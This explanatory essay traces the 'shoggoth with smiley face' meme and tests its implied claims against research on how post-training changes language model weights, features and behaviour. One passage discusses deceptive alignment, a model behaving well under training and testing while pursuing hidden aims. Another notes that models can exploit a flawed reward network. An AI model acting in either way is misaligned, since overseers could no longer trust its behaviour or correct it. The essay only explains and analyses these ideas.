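# Misleading connotations of the mask and monster metaphor for language models

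## Where does the image of a masked monster come from, and what does it claim?

"Shoggoth with Smiley Face" is the usual name for a drawing of a language model as a tentacled monster holding up a small smiling mask, and for the many later drawings that copy it. Language models are the programs that run chatbots such as ChatGPT. The X user @TetraspaceWest posted the first version on 30 December 2022, one month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The monster comes from *At the Mountains of Madness*, a horror novella that H. P. Lovecraft wrote in 1931, where shoggoths are the shapeless servants of an older race.

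People have since used the picture as an in-joke, as a diagram of how companies train chatbots and, by 2026, as the name of a theory about what a chatbot really is. These uses conflict. The monster and the mask stand for two stages of training, and much of the disagreement is about how those stages relate, so this section explains the training first.

### How a language model becomes an assistant

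A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. After "The cat sat on the", it might give a high probability to "mat", a lower one to "sofa" and almost none to "treaty". To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts.

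Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The network predicts each next token in an enormous collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads. After every batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. This is the only task, but it is hard to do well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model must keep track of what each of them wants and knows. The paper uses the word "persona" for any character that a model has learned to write as.

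A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining. It continues text, and it answers a question only when an answer is the likely continuation. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives an example in which the prompt is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. The base model GPT-3 continued with similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang. That is a reasonable guess about how the document continues, since a line like the prompt could easily come from a list of exercises. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, began with "People went to the moon".

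All such further training is called post-training. For ChatGPT, it had two main parts. The first was fine-tuning on examples. People wrote good replies to sample requests, and the network trained on predicting those replies, much as it had trained on web pages. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compared several replies to the same request, a second network learned to predict which reply they would prefer, and training then adjusted the language model to favour replies that the second network scored highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls RLHF "an important technical and storytelling tool". The word "storytelling" fits because, for a while, people used "RLHF" as shorthand for everything that separates a chatbot from a raw text predictor. Developers now also use other methods, above all reinforcement learning on programming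 and mathematics, where a computer can check the result.

After post-training, a model writes by default as one persona, which researchers call the Assistant. A base model will already play a rough version of this character if given a transcript that opens with helpful replies, and Marks and colleagues mention an early setup that used fourteen sample conversations for this purpose. Post-training refines the character. They also distinguish the Assistant from the network that writes it. We can discuss what a character like David wants from Linda without supposing that the network wants anything. The masked monster later came to stand for the question of whether the network itself wants something, apart from its characters.

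### The simulator idea

Three months before the drawing, in September 2022, a pseudonymous writer called janus published the essay "Simulators" on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. Older writing on AI risk, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and others, had imagined advanced AI as an agent that pursues a goal of its own, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions. janus argued that a base model is a simulator of the text it trained on, rather than any of these, and that the characters in its output are simulacra. In *What's With the Shoggoths?*, a set of course slides on the meme, Lambert adds that, as a result, no single character in the output is the model's identity.

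janus leaned on a comparison with physics. The laws of physics govern a falling rock and a scheming politician alike, and they do not share the politician's aims. In the same way a base model can write a villain's plan, then the accident that ruins it, then the speech of the detective who explains what went wrong. All three come from one set of weights. To ask which of them the model "really" agrees with is, on this view, to ask the wrong kind of question.

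The essay was mostly about base models. In it, janus largely put off the question of what RLHF does to a simulator, which the drawing then addressed.

### From monstrous pictures to a monstrous network

People had already linked shoggoths to AI. In their November 2024 study *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, Goujon and Ricci searched X for posts that combined the word "shoggoth" with terms such as "AI" or "RLHF". The search returned 2,520 posts, and they kept 1,271 after cleaning. These posts dated from February 2014 to January 2024 and included 630 images. Goujon and Ricci then grouped the images by visual similarity and read forum threads, blogs and press articles alongside them.

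Goujon and Ricci trace the comparison to the summer of 2015 and to DeepDream, a Google tool for visualising what an image-recognition network has learned. DeepDream turned photographs of clouds and kittens into slug-like tangles of eyes and dog faces. When one such image leaked onto Reddit, a commenter wondered whether the computer had created a shoggoth. People later made shoggoths with programs that generate pictures from written descriptions. Until December 2022, they find, the comparison was mainly aesthetic, based on tentacles, eyes and gloom. The monster was the picture a network produced, until @TetraspaceWest used it to represent the network itself.

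A keyword search misses posts that show the picture without the word. This should affect estimates of how far the meme spread after the drawing appeared more than it affects results from earlier years, when there was no famous image to recognise and anyone making the comparison more or less had to name the creature.

The drawing is a crude Microsoft Paint sketch, in black outline, of two nearly identical creatures side by side. The left one is labeled "GPT-3" and the right one "GPT-3 + RLHF". The only other difference is a smiley-face mask on one of the right creature's tentacles. *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, shows the post that the drawing answered, in which another user complained that humans could not accept the truth about GPT-3 and had modified it to be understandable. Some two months later, the drawing had only 621 likes.

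Two details in Goujon and Ricci count against reading the sketch too closely. The creature's outline copies a monster from the webcomic *Homestuck*, so it is not a careful rendering of anything in Lovecraft, and the label is slightly wrong because ChatGPT grew out of GPT-3.5. According to the 2026 essay *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, the artist, @TetraspaceWest, wanted a "recognizable visual shorthand for something inhuman and incomprehensible". The essay at first described the drawing as satire of the idea that RLHF merely hides an alien system, but the passage was corrected after a commenter objected that the artist agreed with the idea.

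### How the picture changed as it spread

In mid-January 2023, janus posted a version with a speech bubble in which the masked creature says it simply exhibits the behaviours its creators engineered into it. Goujon and Ricci read this as a jab at OpenAI as the party really responsible for whatever ChatGPT does wrong. It could equally be a joke about the stilted modesty of early chatbots.

On 26 January the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published "Janus' Simulators", an essay that connected the drawing to the theory and helped to make the drawing famous. Its section headings refer to the maskless shoggoth on the left and the masked one on the right. Alexander argues that a simulator stays a simulator under RLHF. If trainers punish it for simulating bad characters, it will simulate good ones, until, in a line that Lambert quotes, "it only ever simulates one character, the HHH Assistant"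 (the letters stand for helpful, harmless and honest). In this account the shoggoth is the machinery of prediction and the mask is a character it produces. The machinery has no purpose of its own, so the mask does not hide a plotter. Alexander also argues that the creature is less foreign than it looks, because humans too are prediction engines that reward and punishment have trained into a pleasing character.

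@TetraspaceWest marked the occasion with a colour version, which had a green body and an acid-yellow mask. Ten days later, on 5 February, the artist @anthrupad posted the version that most people now know. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, describes it as a heaving mass of tentacles and eyestalks behind a human face, with a feeler that comes out of the mouth like a tongue and curls around a smiley. The mass is labelled "Unsupervised Learning", meaning pretraining, the human face is labelled "Supervised Fine-tuning", and the smiley is labelled "RLHF", with the note "cherry on top".

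The cherry alludes to an older image by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who in 2016 compared machine learning to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. The image is about quantity. Pretraining often takes 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, and the human ratings used to train a 2023 chatbot were tiny by comparison. But size in a drawing is easy to mistake for importance. @anthrupad's picture also shows the three stages of training as objects stacked on top of one another, which is misleading because all three adjust weights in the same network.

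Elon Musk posted an image of a shoggoth on 22 February, with a chatbot's standard disclaimer as the caption. Know Your Meme counted 72,000 likes before he deleted it. In early March Helen Toner, a policy researcher who then sat on OpenAI's board, used the shoggoth picture to explain the stages of training in a thread that drew nearly 700,000 views. Goujon and Ricci describe two uses of the image in these months. People who followed AI closely recognised one another by it, on stickers, mugs and plush toys, and it also served as a teaching aid for everyone else. Posts rose steeply from February and then declined, with a brief revival when the *New York Times* covered the subject.

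Around the same time, people began to describe a chatbot's odd behavior as a glimpse under the mask. A pre-release version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the *Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it wanted to be "free" and "alive". Farrell and Shalizi report in *Behold the AI shoggoth* that a friend in the industry congratulated Roose on "glimpsing the shoggoth". Lambert puts "glitch tokens" in the same category. These are odd strings of text, described by two researchers in February 2023, that produced bizarre replies. This way of talking assumes that odd replies reveal what lies beneath the chatbot's characters. A chatbot that says it longs for freedom may be revealing that, or it may have slipped into another character, of a kind common in science fiction.

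### What the artist said, and what readers heard

Roose's profile of the meme, published in the *Times* on 30 May 2023, contains the nearest thing to an official interpretation. O'Toole (2024) reproduces the passage in *Meme in AI*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. @TetraspaceWest told Roose that the shoggoth stands for something that "thinks in a way that humans don't understand" and that is totally different from the way humans think. The comparison implied that a language model's true nature might be unknowable, but not necessarily that the model was evil or sentient.

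By saying "not necessarily", the artist left open that a model might be evil, but did not use the picture to claim that it is. The common understanding is very different. In the same note, O'Toole describes AI systems as incomprehensible creatures, indifferent to what humanity needs, and says the mask lets the creature pretend to care. Both the indifference and the pretence are additions to the artist's account. Know Your Meme instead explains the image as a picture of chatbots whose makers hide their true powers in order to sell them to the public. That is a complaint about restrictions, and it doesn't assume that the chatbot has an alien or dishonest mind. Farrell says both that there are only "sets of weighted mathematical vectors" behind the mask and that something alien lurks there.

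### The shoggoth in 2025 and 2026

The image is still in wide use, though people now attach it to more than RLHF. Lambert, who handed out shoggoth stickers at a party during the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025, thinks the meme is in many ways stronger than ever, and now less about RLHF than about how little anyone understands these models, especially as companies scale up newer kinds of reinforcement learning. The team at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, calls any language model "shoggoth", according to a comment under *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*. Their stated reason is that saying "Claude" encourages people to picture something human, and they would rather remember that they are dealing with alien entities they do not fundamentally understand or trust. Accidental Intelligence's *Apocalypse Mascots* features a joke mascot for coding agents that grows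 eyes and hands as the user grants the agent more access, and holds up the smiley face from the 2022 meme while it works.

In technical writing, "shoggoth" has acquired a narrower sense. Marks and colleagues use "masked shoggoth" for the view, which they call popular, that the network has agency of its own and plays the Assistant for inscrutable reasons. They contrast it with an "operating system" view, in which the network merely runs the Assistant and only the characters pursue goals. The LessWrong post *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* links the masked shoggoth to deceptive alignment, the worry that a model might behave well during training and testing while pursuing objectives of its own. Alexander's 2023 shoggoth would fit the operating-system view, so the same image has been used to illustrate both views.

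Some people have redrawn the picture. In *Clement Dumas's Shortform*, Dumas discusses a version by the user @vgel in which the mask also influences the shoggoth, whereas in the original only the shoggoth could influence the mask. The reasoning is that whatever a character writes becomes part of the text the network has to continue, so the character has some influence over the network.

### Four claims in one picture

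The drawing suggests at least four ideas at once, with no argument for any of them.

1. The surface is separable. The mask is a small object on the end of a tentacle, and the creature is the same with it or without it. Post-training, by analogy, adds a thin friendly layer and leaves what is underneath as it was.
2. A single hidden entity lies beneath. There is one body behind the mask, and it is the body that holds the mask up. A model, by analogy, contains one thing that is distinct from the Assistant and in charge of it.
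3. What lies beneath is malevolent. The creature is a horror monster, and monsters that wear smiles usually mean harm.
4. What lies beneath is alien. It does not think as people think, and perhaps people could never understand how it does.

Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. If post-training were a thin layer over a large cast of ordinary human characters, most of them decent and none in charge, the surface would be separable but the rest of the picture would be wrong. If a single agent with familiar, kind motives sat behind the Assistant, and post-training had reshaped it all the way through, there would be a hidden entity, but it would be neither malevolent nor alien, and there would be no removable layer. A network could also calculate in ways no human can follow and want nothing, in which case only the claim that it is alien would be true. Finally, training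 might produce a network that is hostile without a hidden agent, because nearly all its characters, including the Assistant, are cruel in human ways.

People who use the image differ in which of these claims they make. The artist claimed only alienness in a statement to the *Times*, though the two matching bodies in the drawing also imply a separable surface. Alexander kept the mask, dropped the hidden agent and played down the alienness. The view that Marks and colleagues label "masked shoggoth" includes a hidden agent whose goals may be alien but need not be hostile. O'Toole describes an indifferent creature that feigns concern. The choice of monster suggests malevolence, but none of them asserts it outright.

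## Is post-training a separable layer on top of the pretrained network?

Unlike the masked creature in the drawing, an ordinary post-trained model has no distinct part that an engineer could identify as the friendly part, with the rest being the base model. The layer picture is partly right, though, about how little post-training adds. Whether post-training is a separate layer and how much it adds are easy to confuse, because "superficial" can mean either "on the surface" or "slight".

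### One set of numbers

A language model is mostly a stack of layers, and each layer contains several large grids of weights, called matrices. Text goes in as lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies the lists by its matrices and passes the result to the next layer, and the last layer's output becomes the probabilities for the next token. To adjust the weights, a training program works backwards from the output and calculates a gradient for every weight in every layer, which shows whether increasing that weight slightly would make the desired tokens more or less likely.

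Post-training uses gradients to adjust the same weights as pretraining. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of a model's weights received a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Developers can freeze part of a network, but by default training does not reserve some weights for manners and others for knowledge.

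If W is one of the model's weight matrices before post-training and ΔW is the total change post-training makes to it, the finished model contains only their sum, W + ΔW. A weight that went from 0.50 to 0.53 is stored as 0.53, with no record that 0.03 of it came from post-training.

Anyone who has the weights from before and after post-training can still subtract one set from the other to recover ΔW, up to rounding error, and then scale it up or down. Altaf (2026) did this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. Shrinking the whole change to about three quarters of its size raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 62.3% to 65.8%. A similar shrinkage seemed to lower the score on a harder science test by about three points, but that test had 198 questions, so the drop could be chance.

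Isolating what post-training changed requires subtracting the weights of the model that post-training started from. Altaf compared the published base version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with its published fine-tuned version and found that the two sets of weights were unrelated. The actual starting model was available only on a side branch of the repository. Yet the difference between the unrelated weights looked much like a real post-training change by the usual statistics, so someone who subtracted the wrong base model could have mistaken the result for the effect of post-training.

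One common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), does produce a detachable piece. Developers freeze W and train two thin matrices whose product serves as ΔW. If they keep these matrices in a separate file, they can remove the change by deleting the file. They can also permanently add the product to W, which leaves a single set of weights. Even when kept separate, the LoRA matrices act inside the network, on whichever weight matrices the developers chose, rather than between the network and the user.

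### How a small change can reach everywhere

LoRA works because a change to a matrix can be described with few numbers and still alter every entry. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a realistic size, has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-one change to it is defined by a list u, with one number for each row, and a list v, with one number for each column. It adds u_i × v_j to the entry in row i and column j. The two lists contain 8,192 numbers in total, about one for every 2,000 entries, and if none of those numbers is zero, the change alters every entry in the matrix.

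In a two-by-two example with u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 5), the change adds 3 and 5 to the first row of the matrix, and 6 and 10 to the second. The second row of numbers added is double the first, which is why so few numbers can describe the whole change.

For an input list x, the old matrix produced Wx, and the new one produces Wx + (v·x)u, where v·x measures how far x points in the direction v. The change therefore adds the pattern u to the output in proportion to how strongly the pattern v appears in the input. In an assistant, v might respond to requests for dangerous instructions and u might push towards refusal. A rank-r change is a sum of r such pieces. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the usual LoRA formula as W₀x + (α/r)BAx, where A and B are the thin matrices and α is a scaling factor. A rank-8 change to our example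 matrix takes 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the matrix's entries.

Reinforcement learning can work with even fewer trainable parameters. A report discussed in *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that rank-one LoRA could match full training. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) goes further with TinyLoRA, in which the few trainable numbers only set how fixed random matrices are mixed. The resulting changes took up less than a kilobyte and often performed nearly as well as full training, but only with reinforcement learning on large models. Extra capacity can even be harmful. *Structure Over Scale* describes reinforcement learning runs in which raising the LoRA rank above a threshold made training fail beyond recovery.

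These results show that some kinds of post-training need to add very little information. They are the best support for the idea that the mask is thin, and they suggest that the base network already holds most of what the assistant uses. But they don't support the idea that the mask sits on the outside of the network, since a kilobyte of settings can change whole matrices in the middle of it.

### Where the changes fall

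When developers train without LoRA, every weight can change. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten published models before and after reinforcement learning, covering seven training algorithms. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the figure was 86%. Fine-tuning on examples left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

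Nearly every layer, and nearly every matrix within each layer, had a similar share of the changed weights. The only exception was a set of small rescaling components, which hardly changed.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training from the same starting model, with every weight outside the changed set frozen. With two algorithms, the new model matched or beat the fully trained one on every test, and its weights were almost the same. The changed set is probably the closest thing to a physical mask that anyone has found, since it is a definite list of weights that accounts for the whole effect of a training stage. But those weights were already part of the base model, and training gave them new values. Deleting them would leave gaps in every layer instead of uncovering the base model.

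Later work has made the list look less definite. Models usually store weights in BF16, a format that keeps about three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that a stored weight changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. A weight of 0.02 would need to move by about 0.00008, but a typical step in reinforcement learning is closer to 0.000003. The training program keeps a more precise copy in which these small steps accumulate, but at any single step about 99% of the weights look unchanged in BF16. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also notes that almost all the weights can change in the precise copy while almost none change in the stored one.

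Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison of published models with a test suited to the BF16 number format. They found that reinforcement learning had left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for fine-tuning on examples. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than fine-tuning, but it changed more than the earlier comparison had found. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, making each update larger, most of the weights that had appeared unchanged now changed. The small share of changed weights is therefore partly a result of BF16 rounding away small updates.

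They also found that the base model largely determines where the visible changes occur. Five runs from one starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one middle layer, the average overlap between two runs was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. When they rearranged certain layers internally without changing the model's behaviour, the overlap in those layers fell to chance. These changes follow the internal structure of the particular network, whereas a mask could in principle fit any face.

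Researchers disagree about which layers change most. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most of the changes from reinforcement learning fall in the intermediate layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread evenly. Several studies from 2020 to 2023 found that fine-tuning mostly altered the upper layers, which are nearest the output. Those studies are the best evidence that fine-tuning changes a literal surface, but the newer measurements, made on models much closer to today's assistants, don't support this.

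The size of the change is separate from its spread. Altaf measured size as the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For seven pairs of base models and assistants with up to 8 billion weights, the change was 1% to 13% of the size of the original weights. In OLMo 2 1B, fine-tuning on examples changed the weights by 9.8%, and the preference training and reinforcement learning that followed each changed them by less than half a percent. @anthrupad's label for RLHF, "cherry on top", fits those proportions quite well.

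But changing a network's weights by a few percent can either wreck it or turn it into a chatbot, depending on the direction of the change. Altaf took the base version of Qwen3-0.6B and added random numbers to each matrix, with the same total size as the real post-training change to that matrix. The model's GSM8K score fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The real change produced a working assistant that scored 64.5%.

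The same experiment is evidence that the original text predictor did not remain unchanged behind the Assistant in this model. Altaf measured each version's perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text, where a lower score means better prediction. The base model scored 18.1. The randomly damaged version could barely do arithmetic, but it still predicted text better than the assistant, scoring 33.1 to the assistant's 50.1.

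Altaf shows that post-training's changes to the weights consist of a few strong rank-one pieces and a long tail of weak ones, using measures that give more weight to the strongest pieces. Neither "low-rank", as one might expect of a thin mask, nor "full-rank" describes this structure well. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank, but we can infer little from this kind of count because a matrix of pure noise also has nearly full rank.

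The shape of the change does not distinguish training in good manners from other training. Altaf fine-tuned the same small models separately on instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code, and the change from instruction training did not stand out from the other two. Preference training gave the same shape even after he swapped the preferred and rejected replies in a random half of the pairs, which left no consistent preference to learn. These were small training runs on models of at most half a billion weights, but his measurements of larger published models fit the same pattern.

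### Do the base model's concepts survive?

It is hard to tell from a network's weights what it represents, because many small adjustments to them could either preserve its concepts or disrupt them. Researchers therefore also compare activations, the lists of numbers that a layer produces as it processes each token. A single number rarely means anything by itself. Concepts seem to correspond to directions, which are patterns across many numbers in the list. A network can represent far more concepts than the list has numbers because only a few concepts are active at any moment.

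A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to find these directions. It learns a large dictionary of features by rebuilding each activation as a weighted sum of just a few of them. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and try to work out what it represents. If a dictionary learned from a base model also rebuilds the activations of the assistant made from that model, the two models must share most of their features. Marks and colleagues cite three studies from 2024, and Anthropic's own tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, as evidence that dictionaries typically transfer well from base model to assistant.

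A crosscoder makes the comparison more directly by learning one dictionary for both models at once. Each feature j has a single strength f_j for a given text, but two directions, b_j for the base model and c_j for the chat model:

base activation ≈ f_1b_1 + f_2b_2 + …

chat activation ≈ f_1c_1 + f_2c_2 + …

If b_j shrinks to nearly zero while c_j does not, the feature helps explain only the chat model. If the two have about the same length, the models share the feature.

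Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version. Their first attempt used the standard method, which penalises long directions, and produced 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Most of these were artefacts, and about two thirds were substantially present in the base model as well. The penalty can push a short but real base direction to zero, or split one shared concept into two features that appear to belong to different models.

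A better method, which limits how many features can be active at once, found that 134 of 73,728 features (0.2%) were chat-only and 62,373 (85%) were shared. Nearly all the rest fell between these two categories. Two Llama models from Meta had 97 and 17 chat-only features.

Minder and colleagues also compared an Nvidia reasoning model before and after a long run of reinforcement learning, and found no features unique to the later version. Yet Zhu and colleagues found that over 60% of the stored weights had changed in the same line of models.

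The few chat-only features in Gemma are mostly what one would expect an assistant to need. Some activate on harmful requests, one on false statements by the user, and another on questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% activate mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

These features also affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues added the contributions of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the predictions with those of the real chat model. Over roughly the first ten tokens of a reply, adding the 1,588 features that leaned most towards the chat model, about 2% of the dictionary, closed half the gap. Adding the next 1,588 closed only 6% of it.

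The 0.2% figure, however, covers only the features that the crosscoder found, and the crosscoder doesn't find everything. Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's activations that the dictionary failed to rebuild carried at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part it did rebuild. The method is also biased towards shared features, because it can favour one that helps a little with both models over one that helps a lot with only one. Minder and colleagues tried a version without this bias, which produced more chat-only features but also more artefacts. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that post-training has attached to new triggers. Shared features aren't necessarily unchanged either, since the two models' directions differed noticeably in about four in ten of them.

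Marks and colleagues raise the broader worry that features a model keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features it learns from scratch in post-training. If so, interpretability research would keep finding reuse because reused features are easier to detect, and more studies with the same tools would not remove this doubt. Still, the dictionaries reconstruct most of the activity in both models, which would be surprising if post-training had reorganised the network wholesale.

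Post-training changes weights throughout the network and leaves no separate part that someone could remove, so the layer picture is wrong on both points. It is roughly right, though, in suggesting that post-training changes little. The change is usually small relative to the weights it alters, reinforcement learning in particular needs very little capacity, and most of the concepts that researchers can find in the finished model were already in the pretrained network.

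A developer with the weights from before and after post-training can subtract the whole change, but this restores the earlier network, which predicts Wikipedia text better and continues a request with more requests. That network is not running "under the mask" during a conversation with the Assistant. If anything else is, it must be in the post-trained weights, which means the training that produced the Assistant has also shaped it.

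## How much does post-training change what a model can do and say?

A small change to a network's weights can greatly change its behaviour, so measuring the change in weights doesn't show how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from post-training. In @anthrupad's drawing, all the power is in the body and the mask adds only a pleasant expression. Researchers have debated a more careful version of this idea since 2023, first for fine-tuning on examples and more recently for reinforcement learning.

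### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training, which they call alignment, teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with users. If that is right, post-training should need very few examples. Zhou and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 pairs of requests and replies, without reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and they wrote most of the rest themselves.

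Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other chatbots on 300 new requests. They rated LIMA's reply as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than the reply from DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA could also hold a conversation of several turns, although its training set contained no such conversations, and adding 30 examples made it much better at this.

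These results show that a model needs little training to learn an assistant's format. They are weaker evidence about abilities, because raters judged which reply they preferred, often on topics the web covers thoroughly, such as trip planning and parenting advice. Light training was somewhat less effective for safety. With 13 safety-related training examples, LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive requests, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent.

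Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared a base model with its post-trained version token by token. They took replies written by Llama-2-7b-chat, a small assistant from Meta. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the reply so far, and checked how highly it ranked the assistant's next token. Across 1,000 requests, the assistant's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly words like "Thank", "However" and "cannot". In one example, the base model could supply the answer, "Chihuahua", once the reply had opened with "Thank you for asking! The".

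This method underestimates the effect of post-training. The base model predicts each token from what the assistant has already written. Once the assistant has written "I'm sorry, but I", the base model will probably continue the refusal too, and the method counts those later tokens as unchanged. But a single changed token in a hundred, such as "cannot", may determine what the rest of the response is about.

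A second result from Lin and colleagues avoids this problem. They left the base model's weights unchanged and gave it a prompt with three sample exchanges and some general instructions. On their tests, two strong base models prompted this way matched or beat their own post-trained versions. The models were from 2023, and the post-trained versions had far less post-training than a current assistant, but the result is good evidence that a base model of that time could already act as an assistant.

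### Style is quick to learn and skill is slower

Later tests used tasks with right answers instead of preference ratings. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. On the GSM8K mathematics test, the LIMA copy scored 14.7% and the mathematics copy 46.5%. They also had GPT-4o judge the same replies using LIMA's own instructions for judges. It preferred the LIMA copy in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy in 0.24%. So the kind of preference test that had supported the hypothesis could favour a model that sounded like a chatbot but usually gave wrong answers.

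Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew into the thousands. The researchers concluded that the hypothesis was an oversimplification at best.

Part of this disagreement was about definitions. If "learned in pretraining" means that a few examples should bring a model to its best possible score, the hypothesis fails. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition that makes the target score explicit. The complexity of a task T at a score δ, given a model with weights θ, is

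C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ for free.

The program may contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a set of weight changes. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

The programs needed for a decent score are very short. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as a paragraph of plain text, raised the pretrained Olmo3 32B's score on GSM8K to 72.2%. None of the three pretrained models in the study scored above 29.6% on its own. No program that the researchers tried raised the score of a randomly initialised version of the smaller Olmo3 7B above 1.1%, so the ability came from pretraining.

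The pretrained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself, to reach its highest GSM8K score, 58.4%. After the developers' post-training, the same model reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made little further difference. Some of that improvement may reflect familiarity, because the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems. Even so, post-training made improvements that would otherwise have taken gigabytes of adjustments.

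The hypothesis therefore holds for adequate performance on many tasks, but it becomes less plausible as the required performance rises. It also fails if "superficial" means the literal surface of the network. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested this by retraining only the final step, which turns the network's last list of numbers into token probabilities. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, this was not enough for good performance on GSM8K.

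### How RLHF changes the odds

A formula from the theory of RLHF seems to support the idea that post-training only rearranges what a base model already contains. In its usual form, RLHF not only rewards well-rated replies but also penalises a model for moving away from the model it started as. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the quantity to maximise as

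J(π) = (average reward of replies drawn from π) − β · D(π, π₀).

Here π₀(x) is the starting model's probability of writing the whole reply x, and π(x) is the new model's. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over replies drawn from the new model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to replies that the starting model would rarely write. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

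The best possible π has a simple form:

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where r(x) is the reward for x and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which turns it into β log Z − β · D(π, π*). The first part does not depend on π, and the second is at its best when π equals π*.

Suppose a request has only two possible replies, a common one with reward 0 and a rarer one with reward 1, and that β is 0.25.

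| Reply | Base probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Rarer | 0.1 | 1 | 54.6 | 5.46 | 0.86 |

The products add up to 6.36, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The probability of the rarer reply stops at 0.86 because raising it further would increase the penalty more than the reward. Always giving the rarer reply would bring a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.58, for a net of 0.42, compared with 0.46 for the mixture in the table. If β were 1, the probability of the rarer reply would rise only to 0.23.

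People understandably take this to mean that RLHF reweights the base model, because every reply keeps its old probability as a starting point and two replies with equal rewards keep their old ratio. In this example, a reply that the base model would write once in a billion times could become at most 54.6 times as likely, which is still less than once in 18 million. Korbak and colleagues compare the process to Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. Marks and colleagues describe a strict version of this view, "fine-tuning = conditioning", in which an assistant is still a text predictor and training has only changed its estimate of who is writing. They think the evidence is somewhat against it.

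The formula describes an ideal end point that real training may not reach. The language model may be unable to represent it exactly, and training moves towards it using a limited number of sampled replies. The reward network also makes mistakes, which language models can exploit, as Korbak and colleagues note. The exponential then raises the probability of replies that the reward network wrongly scores highly.

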